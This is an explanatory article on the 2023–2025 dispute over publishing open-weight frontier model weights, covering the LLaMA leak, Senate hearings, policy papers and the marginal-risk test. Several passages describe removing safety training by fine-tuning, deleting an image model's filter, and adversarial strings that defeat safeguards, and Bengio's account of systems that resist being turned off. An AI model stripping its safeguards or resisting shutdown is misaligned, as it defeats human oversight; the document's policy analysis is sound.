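# Safety advocates' efforts to restrict open-weight frontier models, 2023 to 2025

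## Open weights and how their release became a safety issue

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. From 2023, some AI safety organisations and researchers argued that developers should not publish the weights of frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Their main reason was that developers cannot recall weights once they are published. They made this argument to Congress, the White House and California's legislature, and in a federal consultation. Meta and much of the open-source software world opposed them. During 2024 and 2025, many advocates settled for narrower demands, such as safety testing before release.

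### Weights, fine-tuning and open source

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are numbers the model uses in those calculations. Training adjusts them little by little, over an enormous number of examples, until the model does its task well. Meta trained LLaMA, the model at the centre of the 2023 dispute, to predict the next word in a text. The largest version had 65 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, according to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). Training is the expensive part, and anyone who has the finished weights and the much shorter code that describes the model's structure can run the model without repeating the training.

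Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, and users send and receive text through a web page or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests). Users of an open-weight model have their own copy of the weights.

Anyone who has the file can fine-tune the model as they choose. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gives a harmless example. After further training on Amazon product reviews, the company's GPT-2 model could write a review for a given star rating and product category. Other changes need no new data. Quantisation, for example, stores each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. All of these changes take far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models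 with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) expected that gap to widen. "Dual-use foundation model" is the US government's term for a large general model that could seriously threaten security or public health.

Open source requires more than open weights. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defined the term for AI. People must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make that possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers of open-weight models usually leave out the code and the data, so outsiders can run and adapt the model but cannot reproduce its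 training or trace the source of a bias. Meta's models fall short of the definition, which Meta immediately rejected, as SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) reported. Many people on both sides of the dispute still say "open source" when they mean open weights. The missing code and data matter less for safety than for science, because the weights are enough to run and modify the model.

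### What changes once the weights are public

The NTIA named three consequences of publishing a model's weights: others can modify the model, the developer can no longer control or monitor its use, and users can run it on their own machines.

The ability to modify open-weight models matters most to the safety argument. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are encoded in the weights. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away and share the altered model. In the agency's judgement, this limits the value of such safeguards. Closed models' safeguards can also be bypassed, because users share prompts that elicit forbidden answers and some developers let customers fine-tune closed models through the API. Even so, the agency judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

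Developers permanently lose control over copies of a model once other people have downloaded its weights. A company that runs a closed model can monitor for abuse, close accounts, fix flaws or shut the model down, but it can do none of this to copies that other people hold. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete a file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can share it another way. The French company Mistral AI first released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another without central control.

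A hospital or bank can run a model locally without sending records to the developer, which is one of the best reasons to do so. But the developer then cannot see what the user does with the model. The NTIA noted, however, that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are easier to apply than they are to a small model on somebody's laptop.

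Supporters of open release acknowledge that developers lose control of a model's weights once they are released. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that the companies that urged Washington in July 2026 not to restrict open weights granted this, and also that modified versions are hard to trace. The two sides disagree about how much harm follows, and whether a restriction would prevent it or only take the models away from people who would use them well.

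### The worry before 2023

Concern about releasing advanced AI openly predates these models. In December 2015, just after OpenAI's founders had promised to make their work available to everyone, the blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who would test an advanced AI for as long as safety required, and Dr. Amoral, who only wanted to finish first. If Dr. Good published every discovery, Dr. Amoral could use it and skip the testing, and everyone else would have to move as fast as the least careful developer. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was more divided. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* argued that openness about code and science would probably do good in the near term but could also leave the leading developers closer together at the end of the race. If making a system controllable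 took six extra months, a leader with rivals close behind could not take that time without losing the lead. Both men were writing about ideas and source code. Weights became the issue in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version for fear that people would use the full one to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. The digital-rights group EFF criticised the company for suggesting dangers without supporting its claims. OpenAI then published larger versions in stages, and the full model after nine months. By then its research partners had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

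### LLaMA, the senators and Llama 2

Meta announced LLaMA, in four sizes, on 24 February 2023. It argued that few researchers had the resources to train or run the largest models, which held back work on why such models produce biased or false text and how to stop it. Smaller models that needed less computing power, it said, would let more people study the problem. Meta gave the weights, under a noncommercial licence, only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case.

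This middle course lasted about a week. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly. Somebody also asked Meta, on the company's own code page, to add the link. LLaMA was then the most powerful language model open to the public, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, and it matched or beat much larger models on standard tests. All three consequences that the NTIA would later name occurred in this case. Users put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, Meta sent takedown requests, and the model was soon running on a laptop, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA into a chatbot called Alpaca.

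Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all" because the public still had little access, while every malicious actor who looked for it had plenty. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that nobody knew the full abilities of these models, so each new one in circulation meant "rolling the dice" on somebody finding a truly dangerous ability. He added that policy discussions were therefore turning to control of both the models and the computers that train them.

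Congress took up the leak three months later. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. On 6 June they wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks, arguing that Meta should have known the model would get out because it had distributed it with so few protections. They also accused the company of having made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which a supposed son begs for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

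The senators cited little evidence of actual harm. Their examples were people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, which Stanford had withdrawn partly because it gave wrong answers. They wrote that misuse for spam and cybercrime was "easy to imagine". They did not mention biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control, the dangers that most concern safety advocates. They acknowledged that open access lets more people find and fix flaws and that closed development could entrench a few large firms. One of their nine questions, central to the later dispute, was whether Meta had a policy on when a model is too capable to make public. Another was whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA through an API instead. Policy researchers call this structured access, because chosen users get controlled use of a model without receiving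 its weights.

Experts who spoke to VentureBeat saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Zuckerberg declined to comment, though Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. Six weeks later, on 18 July, it published Llama 2, with weights free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) pointed to more than 100,000 requests for the first model and argued that openness was safer because thousands of developers would test the model and fix its problems quickly. This argument is stronger for the next version of a model than for the one already released, because a fix reaches only people who choose to install it. Meta had also hired outsiders to attack the chat version of Llama 2 and look for failures, and it banned certain uses. But it also published the underlying pretrained model, which had not gone through the same safety training.

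Many safety advocates thought Llama 2 was too open, but the Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* argued that it did not qualify as open source because its licence limits commercial use for some users and forbids certain purposes altogether. Within days of the release, Meta joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in making voluntary pledges to the White House. Fortune (2023) highlighted the pledge to protect model weights. It covered only unreleased weights, so Meta remained free to publish its own.

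### Who the safety advocates are

The advocates in this dispute include research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, campaign groups such as the Future of Life Institute, individual scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, and a few company leaders, including Clark. They all believe that advanced AI could do harm on a very large scale, through misuse or a loss of human control, but they have never held a single view of open weights. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), published by the Future of Life Institute, already reported disagreement about openness within the safety community and described the fear of concentrating power over advanced AI as justified.

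Scott Alexander changed his position, and by August 2026 he called himself neutral in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He wrote that he knew of no safety organisation that made open weights the centre of its campaigning. He explained that people in 2015 expected advanced AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone become a leading developer. Training turned out to require vast computing power, so a person who downloads the weights can use a model but cannot easily build its successor. His description of a quiet, neutral movement fits 2026 better than 2023, when several institutes and scientists asked for limits on publishing weights.

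### Main events, 2019 to 2026

- February to November 2019: OpenAI withholds the full GPT-2 model, then publishes it in stages.
- March 2023: An unknown person posts the weights of Meta's LLaMA online.
- 6 June 2023: Senators Blumenthal and Hawley ask Meta to account for the leak.
- 18 July 2023: Meta publishes the weights of Llama 2 for research and commercial use.
- October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that calls for a study of open weights.
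- July 2024: The NTIA finds too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for good.
- October 2024: The Open Source Initiative publishes its definition of open-source AI.
- 24 July 2026: Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies defend open release in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*.

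## The case for withholding the most capable weights

The argument that safety advocates made in 2023 does not depend on any harm that LLaMA had done. It concerns models more capable than those available at the time, and it has five steps:

1. A developer who publishes weights cannot take them back.
2. People who have the weights can remove the safeguards.
3. Nobody knows everything a model can do on the day of its release.
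4. Models keep getting more capable, and at some point they will be able to give serious help with mass harm.
5. From that point on, publishing the weights does more harm than good, so developers should withhold them, at least for a time.

The claims about recall and safeguards described facts in 2023, and the claim about unknown abilities also rests on experience. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that users often got more out of released models than the developers expected, for example by asking a model to reason step by step. Fine-tuning and tools such as search engines can add further abilities after release. The paper also cited sudden jumps in particular skills as models grow, which other researchers dispute, but the argument does not depend on these jumps. A developer may therefore learn how important it was to keep a model private only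 after publishing it.

The growth of dangerous abilities was a forecast, and the fifth step, a judgement of harms against benefits, depends on it. A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later but cannot take back published weights, which is a reason to wait if the developer is unsure of the dangers and expects to learn more. But publishing a scientific paper or software is also irreversible, so only the forecast about abilities can show which models to withhold.

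Withholding a model also protects people only until someone else offers the same abilities. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that other developers commonly matched or beat new results within one or two years. Google DeepMind built Gopher, which outperformed GPT-3, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. On this evidence, even a perfectly kept restriction only delays access to those abilities, and its value depends on what governments and defenders do in the meantime.

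### Risks, benefits and substitutes

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest version of the case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. They wrote about models that perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a person or better. They avoided the word "frontier" because a dangerous model stays dangerous after a better one overtakes it. Their main concern was extreme risk, meaning significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Their leading examples were biological and chemical weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure.

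Safety advocates described three ways in which published weights help a malicious user. First, the user can run the model without its filters, which for the image generator Stable Diffusion required deleting one line of code. Second, the user can fine-tune the model to restore abilities the developer had trained away or add new ones. Third, the weights can help in attacks on other models. Researchers had used the open-weight models Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 to find strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

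The cost of running a model does little to prevent misuse once its weights are public. Seger and colleagues estimated that the computing to train the largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Large-scale misuse such as mass disinformation would cost far more, but an attacker looking for one flaw in a power grid might need only a few answers from the model.

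Defenders of open release replied that publication helps the people who fix problems more than those who exploit them, as it usually does in software. Seger and colleagues answered with an argument from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. A software flaw is usually easy to find, so attackers may well discover it without help, and a patch usually removes it and reaches most users automatically. A fault in an AI model is harder to trace and rarely has a complete fix. Users also have less reason to install a safety update, since it often removes something the model could do before. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publication would tend to favour attackers as models grew more capable, but they expected the balance to vary from model to model. That is a weak basis for a general rule, though it supports their demand that developers assess each model separately.

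They also took the benefits of open release seriously, and asked how far a less risky method could supply each one.

Publishing a model's weights lets thousands of independent testers examine it, and they may find faults that the company's own staff miss. To get outside scrutiny without publishing the weights, Seger and colleagues proposed staged release, in which the developer offers successively larger versions through an API and watches how people use them. If the developer has to add many safeguards between stages, that is strong evidence that publishing the weights would lead to misuse. They also proposed outside audits before release, like the one the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, had carried out on GPT-4, and rewards for members of the public who report failures. OpenAI had tried such rewards for ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but these revealed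 few problems that its own testers had not already found.

Another benefit of open weights is faster progress. Seger and colleagues thought open weights helped most with new applications and least with building more capable models, since few outsiders had the computing power for that. The benefit to safety research fell in between. Some of that research needs only a model's answers, but studying a model's inner workings requires nearly full access to the weights. They expected withholding the weights to hinder these studies little, because the methods of 2023 could not yet handle the largest models, though that reason weakens as the methods improve.

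The third benefit is spreading control over AI beyond a few companies, and the substitutes look weakest here. Seger and colleagues argued that open release lets more people develop AI but gives the public little say in how companies and governments run it. It can also strengthen the original developer, which can adopt outsiders' improvements and hire from among them. They suggested citizens' assemblies, democratically chosen oversight boards and regulation instead. All of these depend on a company or government giving up some power or using it well, so people who distrust both have little reason to accept them in place of open weights.

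Seger and colleagues acknowledged other drawbacks. Staged release delays the benefits and may drive away the developer's customers. A company that chooses its own auditors may choose lenient ones, so they wanted governments to consider compulsory audits and wanted an independent body to decide which researchers get access. They also proposed giving the weights to vetted researchers, with a unique fingerprint in each copy where possible. But Meta had also vetted the recipients of LLaMA, and the weights still leaked. For a model whose release would be truly dangerous, API access is safer.

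The paper made five recommendations:

- Developers and governments should accept that publishing the weights of certain very capable models will be too dangerous, at least at first.
- Developers should assess the risks rigorously before publishing, including what others could do with the model after fine-tuning it.
- Developers should consider other ways of achieving the aims of open release.
- Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should work out which parts of a model are safe to publish, and when.
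- Governments should oversee open models and enforce safety measures where the stakes are high enough.

Seger and colleagues listed liability law, licences, fines and penalties as enforcement options but did not choose among them. Liability is more flexible, but it applies only after harm has occurred, and courts may struggle to assign blame when a criminal has modified the model. Regulation can stop a release in advance, but it costs more to comply with, and large companies may influence it to their advantage. Seger and colleagues also warned that for-profit companies might use safety as an excuse to hold back competitors.

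Seger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky", and they declined to predict how risky the next generation would be. Elsewhere in the paper, they called it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. These positions are compatible, because one can prepare for a danger without predicting it, but they leave a developer unsure how much evidence would justify publishing a model. Seger and colleagues also allowed that better defences could make a withheld model safe to publish later.

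### What others asked for in 2023

Anderljung and colleagues had published their paper two months earlier, in July. Its 24 listed authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though the paper did not represent their employers' views. The group wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier models, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, perhaps through licences. They discussed open release only briefly, calling it an important public good. But they compared dangerous abilities to newly found security flaws, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has a patch. They suggested that developers should likewise avoid publishing potentially dangerous abilities until they could show that deployment was safe. The comparison is imperfect because a patch provides a natural point to end the secrecy, and no similar event marks when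 a model becomes safe to publish.

On 25 July, a week after Llama 2 came out, the Senate subcommittee that had written to Zuckerberg heard three witnesses: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In written testimony, Bengio (2023) proposed that only licensed people and organisations should have access to the source code and weights of advanced models "beyond a critical threshold of competency". He did not say where the threshold lay. To keep power from concentrating in a few companies, he wanted a substantial share of the licence holders to have a duty to spread the benefits.

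Bengio went further when asked about elections. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he worried that people could cheaply fine-tune a published model to act as an online troll. He said the immediate remedy was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models", and that governments could act on this because so few companies were able to train them. Later in the hearing he made a milder proposal for a government definition of a dangerous system, updated over time, and careful evaluation of future releases against it. He stressed that only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous.

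He also quoted his fellow laureate Geoffrey Hinton: "If nuclear bombs were software, would you allow open source of nuclear bombs?" The comparison shows that a commitment to openness must have some limit, but not that any particular model exceeds it.

Amodei thought that open release was good in most sciences, that small and medium-sized models raised no serious danger, and that the open models published so far posed relatively limited risks. He worried about future models. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help people make biological weapons, and found that existing models could supply some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that AI would be able to supply them all in two or three years. Because a developer loses control of published weights, he challenged supporters of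 open release to find safeguards that survive publication. Anthropic sells access to closed models and stood to gain from limits on open ones, which is a reason to check his forecast carefully.

Russell framed the issue as one of liability. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer made a bomb, he said, a warning on the packet would not excuse the company. He thought the open-source community should start asking whether it was liable for publishing things that were "ripe for misuse". He did not say how large or capable a model would have to be before liability applied.

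On 29 September 2023, protesters gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office. The organisers' announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, described Meta's frontier models as "fundamentally unsafe" because anyone could remove the safety measures. It called on Meta to stop proliferating its models before it released more advanced ones, and to take responsibility for harm that its AI caused. The press notice, insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023), called on Meta to stop publishing the weights of its AI models. Holly Elmore, the organiser, singled out Meta because, unlike other leading developers, it planned to keep publishing weights. Some supporters of the protest thought this policy was dangerous but the existing Llama models were not. Meta continued to publish weights, and its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) set out how it would weigh risk when deciding on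 releases.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil-society groups, made a more moderate version of the same case in October. Its draft, *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023), contained 22 guidelines, which were stricter for more capable and more widely available models. It recommended staged release and restricted access for frontier models until developers had demonstrated adequate safeguards. It also advised developers of less capable open models, and warned against treating size or generality alone as a measure of risk. When the blogger Tim Boucher asked the organisation's online tool for advice on a frontier model with open access, it recommended starting with restricted access and considering open availability only later. He took this as a polite way of telling him not to do it. The revised guidance of Partnership on AI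 (2024) kept frontier models separate. Its checklist for open release covered advanced general-purpose models, while its two checklists for frontier models covered restricted release and closed deployment.

### Misuse and loss of control

Two dangers motivated these demands. A person could deliberately use an AI system to do harm, or the system itself could do harm that nobody intended and that people could not stop. Advocates often mentioned both together, but the two justify different rules.

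Bengio told the senators that AI lowers the skill needed for dangerous work, so the number of people who can obtain a capable model matters. If one person in a million would build a weapon, a model restricted to a few thousand vetted users is much safer than one that anybody can download. Refusals and monitoring can also stop a malicious user who has only API access, but publishing the weights lets that user escape both. This risk of misuse is a reason to restrict only the weights of models that could help with mass harm.

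Closed models can be misused too. One of Bengio's examples of misuse was GPT-4, which non-experts had coaxed into giving advice on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Seger and colleagues wrote that open release was not to blame for malicious use, which can occur through an API if the safeguards are poor. The case against open weights rests on the extra help they give criminals, not on all criminal uses of AI.

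In Bengio's account of the loss-of-control argument, a developer cannot specify everything an AI system should and should not do, just as a contract cannot cover every circumstance. A capable system may then pursue its goal in a way nobody wanted, and may resist being turned off because that would keep it from reaching the goal. Bengio thought this could happen within a few years, though he stressed the uncertainty. In written testimony, Russell (2023) described the same problem as how to keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than their makers.

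This argument also applies to closed developers, who could lose control of their own systems without any criminal involved. The rules it supports therefore cover all developers of very capable systems. A law that covered only published weights would miss the companies with the most capable models. Bengio proposed safety checks before training and limits on what a system can do on the internet. He also proposed strict requirements or bans for methods that might give a system goals of its own, until there was clear evidence that they were safe.

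Publication still makes loss of control harder to manage. It gives the system to many more operators, some of them careless, and the developer can no longer shut down every copy. Russell wanted a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves, and forced recall of systems that break the rules. Neither would work well on a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. But researchers studying how to keep AI under control often need to change a model or look inside it, so withholding weights can slow their work unless developers give them very good access by other means.

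Seger and colleagues relied mainly on the risk of misuse and regarded a model that spreads itself as a more speculative risk. Misuse was the sounder basis for a rule about weights, because even someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control can accept that a detailed weapons adviser should not be free to download. Addressing loss of control requires a much wider set of rules.

### Whether the advocates wanted to ban open models

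The documents show that these proposals, with two partial exceptions, aimed for something narrower than a ban on open-weight AI, though critics often took them as an attempt at one. The table lists the models each demand covered.

| Who | Demand | Models covered | View of models already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seger and colleagues | Assess risks, and withhold if they outweigh benefits | Future models, by ability | No claim that they were too risky |
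| Anderljung and colleagues | Hold back dangerous abilities until deployment is shown to be safe | Probably the next generation, with about 10^26 operations of training as a first guide | No sign of severe risk yet |
| Bengio | Licences for access; at the hearing, also no more releases of large pretrained models | Models above an unspecified level of ability; at the hearing, large models in general | Already a concern for disinformation |
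| Amodei | Safety tests before release; separate obligations for large published models | Future frontier models | Relatively limited risk |
| Russell | Liability for those who publish | No size or ability given | No separate judgement |
| Protesters at Meta | Stop publishing weights | All of Meta's models, with no threshold | "Fundamentally unsafe" |
| Partnership on AI | Restricted access first | Frontier models | Guidance for publishing less capable models |

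The two papers, Amodei and the Partnership on AI all left room for open release, and Seger and colleagues thought that sharing models, including by open release, remained valuable in most cases. The protesters, and Bengio in his answer about elections, called for broader restrictions. The protesters set no threshold, although they targeted a single company and gave its future models as the reason for urgency. Bengio's answer, taken literally, would have stopped the publication of any new large model, including ones no more dangerous than Llama 2, but his written proposal and his later answer were narrower.

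The critics still had a point about the practical effect. Anderljung and colleagues wanted proof of safe deployment before publication, while Seger and colleagues reported that no method could reliably stop people from removing a published model's safeguards. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, its developer cannot supply that proof, so the condition works as a ban until such a method exists. To publish the model, the developer would have to show that it lacked the dangerous ability or that society could now withstand it.

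Such a rule would also cover more models over time. A threshold fixed at a level of ability, as Seger and colleagues proposed, may cover only a handful of models at first, but as training gets cheaper, more developers can reach it, including small companies and universities. Unless defences improve at a similar pace, a rule written for the most capable models will eventually cover ordinary ones.

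## The case for open release, and the marginal-risk test

Many opponents of restrictions thought that keeping weights private would make AI less safe. They made this argument in October 2023 in Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The signatories acknowledged that malicious people could abuse open models and that unprepared developers could deploy them badly, but argued that proprietary technology has the same problems and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

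More than 1,800 people signed the statement, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton. His colleague Joelle Pineau and founders of Mistral AI and Hugging Face also signed, so some signatories had a business interest in open models. Others, such as the journalist Maria Ressa and the security expert Bruce Schneier, came from outside the AI industry. The statement is about a page long and cites no cases. The signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so the statement shows support for openness in general, not for publishing any particular model. Defenders of open release gave their detailed arguments in early 2024, in an academic paper and in comments to the NTIA.

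### What the defenders wanted to protect

Some tests of a model require its weights. Hugging Face told the NTIA that measuring a model's energy use means running it on controlled hardware, and that checks for memorised private text or hidden bias often need internal values that an API may not supply. A company can change the model behind its API at any time, so outsiders may be unable to repeat their own results. A developer that tests its own product has reasons to play down the faults. Hugging Face's business relies on shared models, but readers can assess these points without trusting the company.

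Open developers also tended to disclose more. A submission by 21 researchers, published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), cited an index of how much AI companies reveal about their models, in which open developers did better on nine of 13 main dimensions. However, the index compares companies, and those that publish weights may be more forthcoming in general. The researchers acknowledged that weights do not reveal what data a developer used or how it treated its workers.

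Some defenders of open release did safety research themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) listed studies that open models had made possible, drawing on a collection by Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes its own models. One study traced the parts of a small GPT-2 model that work out which person a sentence refers to. Another showed that a little fine-tuning undoes safety training. A third discovered character strings that defeat safeguards, which Seger and colleagues had cited as a danger of open weights. Both readings are fair, because closed models had the same weakness, and researchers found it by experimenting on open weights and made it public.

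Biderman signed the joint statement and helped write the paper. Another co-author, Peter Henderson of Princeton, had helped show that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. So one can accept that safeguards are fragile without concluding that developers should withhold weights.

This argument supports access for researchers more directly than it supports publication. Hugging Face itself noted, as Seger and colleagues had, that an independent body could grant access for specific projects. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out that closed developers regularly retire old models, which makes earlier experiments impossible to repeat, and that their filters block some legitimate work, such as simulations of how people abuse one another online. An access scheme would have to prevent both problems.

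Open weights help with privacy, since people who run their own copy of a model need not trust a developer's promises about their data. They also spare smaller companies the cost of training. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the computing for the Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at the rental prices of the time. They expected open weights to increase competition among companies that build products on top of models, but not among the few firms that supply the chips and computing power.

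Hugging Face cited a Harvard working paper that valued open-source software at $8.8 trillion, as did the Open Source Initiative in *OSI's responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024). The paper estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. Those estimates are for ordinary software, and applying them to AI models is a guess. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the economic benefits of open models were largely undocumented and asked competition regulators to measure them.

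The defenders' broadest argument concerned the power of closed-model developers, who decide alone what their models will refuse to do. Kapoor and colleagues compared this with social media companies' control over what people may post. People who use an open model can set different limits. The Open Source Initiative went furthest, because its draft definition ruled out even licences that forbid dangerous uses, though it acknowledged an "ongoing tension between something being open and being safe".

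*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warned that if only weaker models were open, workers, small businesses and public agencies would have to rent their tools from a handful of firms, which it called "digital feudalism". It also acknowledged that open release depends on companies willing to pay for it, and that only firms with other profitable businesses may be able to give away such expensive models, perhaps only for a time. Meta had by then delayed its largest open model and suggested that it might keep its future "superintelligence" models closed, citing "novel safety concerns".

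Defenders of open release also doubted that closed models were as safe as the comparison assumed. Hugging Face argued that open weights are more dangerous only if the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the closed model's API does not offer, the company can recognise malicious requests automatically, and its safeguards withstand simple tricks. Recognising malicious requests is hard when criminals and honest programmers ask for similar code. Where these conditions fail, a closed model offered free to millions of people may do more harm than an open one that few people can run. This is a good argument about the safeguards of 2024, but it weakens as companies get better at monitoring their services.

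### The marginal-risk test, step by step

In December 2023, Bommasani and others proposed a way to compare the dangers and benefits of open models in a policy brief. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the brief advised people to judge open models against closed models or existing technology. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues turned this advice into a procedure. They defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older tools, such as web search, already allow. For example, a model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia.

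The procedure has six steps and adapts threat modelling, the method computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to sexual images of real people, altered or generated without their consent.

An assessor first defines the threat by naming the harm, the people who would cause it, their resources and their method. For example, individuals and groups on services such as Reddit and Telegram make images of targets including public figures and people they know.

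The second step is to establish how much of this harm would happen without open models. People made such images with Photoshop for years, and later with simple face-swapping programs. By 2020, one Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, using technology that predates today's general models. Some people used such images for extortion.

Next, the assessor describes the existing defences. The older programs ran on ordinary computers and had spread too widely to suppress. Social media companies could still remove the images, and the non-profit StopNCII helped coordinate removal across platforms. These defences limited the spread of images but did little to stop people from making them.

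The fourth step, the core of the test, is to look for evidence of added risk, which was strong in this case. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the altered model, people with no special skill could use it. Developers of closed image models could block such requests, but users of open ones could easily get around the restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues cited several real cases of clear harm.

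The assessor then considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it generally infeasible to stop the models from spreading. They thought it feasible and justified to act against the images and against models tailored for this purpose. Several legislatures were considering penalties, but it was unclear how well these would work against people who use anonymous or encrypted channels.

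Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties. In this case, even perfect safeguards on future models would not affect models already in circulation. Small platforms and hidden websites could also keep hosting the images after large platforms removed them.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added considerable risk of this kind and that defending against it would be hard. Hugging Face called it the most serious and pressing risk of the new models, but added that the models responsible were well below the size threshold in proposed rules for dual-use models, and that organisations with moderate resources could train them from scratch. Restricting the most capable language models would therefore not have addressed the harm for which there was the clearest evidence.

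Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they applied the same steps to software that finds security flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, and the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in automating the work with open models. They gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same piece of faulty code, and both models found the error. They judged the added risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improvements in models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

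That second assumption is no longer reasonable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that two closed models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. It now considers publishing highly cyber-capable models a persistent and irreversible misuse risk. The original rating was defensible for the models of early 2024 but no longer holds, and the written assumptions make it easy to see why.

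### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then applied the test to seven earlier studies, each examining a different kind of misuse and discussing openness. The table gives their ratings of how fully each study covered the six steps.

| Kind of misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | New defences | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing emails | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | None |
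| Cyberattacks | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | None |
| Disinformation | Full | Partial | None | None | Partial | Full |
| Biological weapons | Full | None | Partial | None | None | None |
| Voice-cloning scams | Full | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Intimate images without consent | Full | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full | Full |

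Only one study was complete, and four contained no evidence on the central question of added risk. The incomplete studies usually showed only that a model could do something harmful. The phishing study, for example, explained how unskilled criminals could use a language model to write convincing personal emails, but did not examine whether those emails would get past the filters in email services and operating systems, which work on messages from both people and machines. The disinformation study measured how much money propagandists could save on writing, but left out the cost of running fake accounts and evading moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was probably larger.

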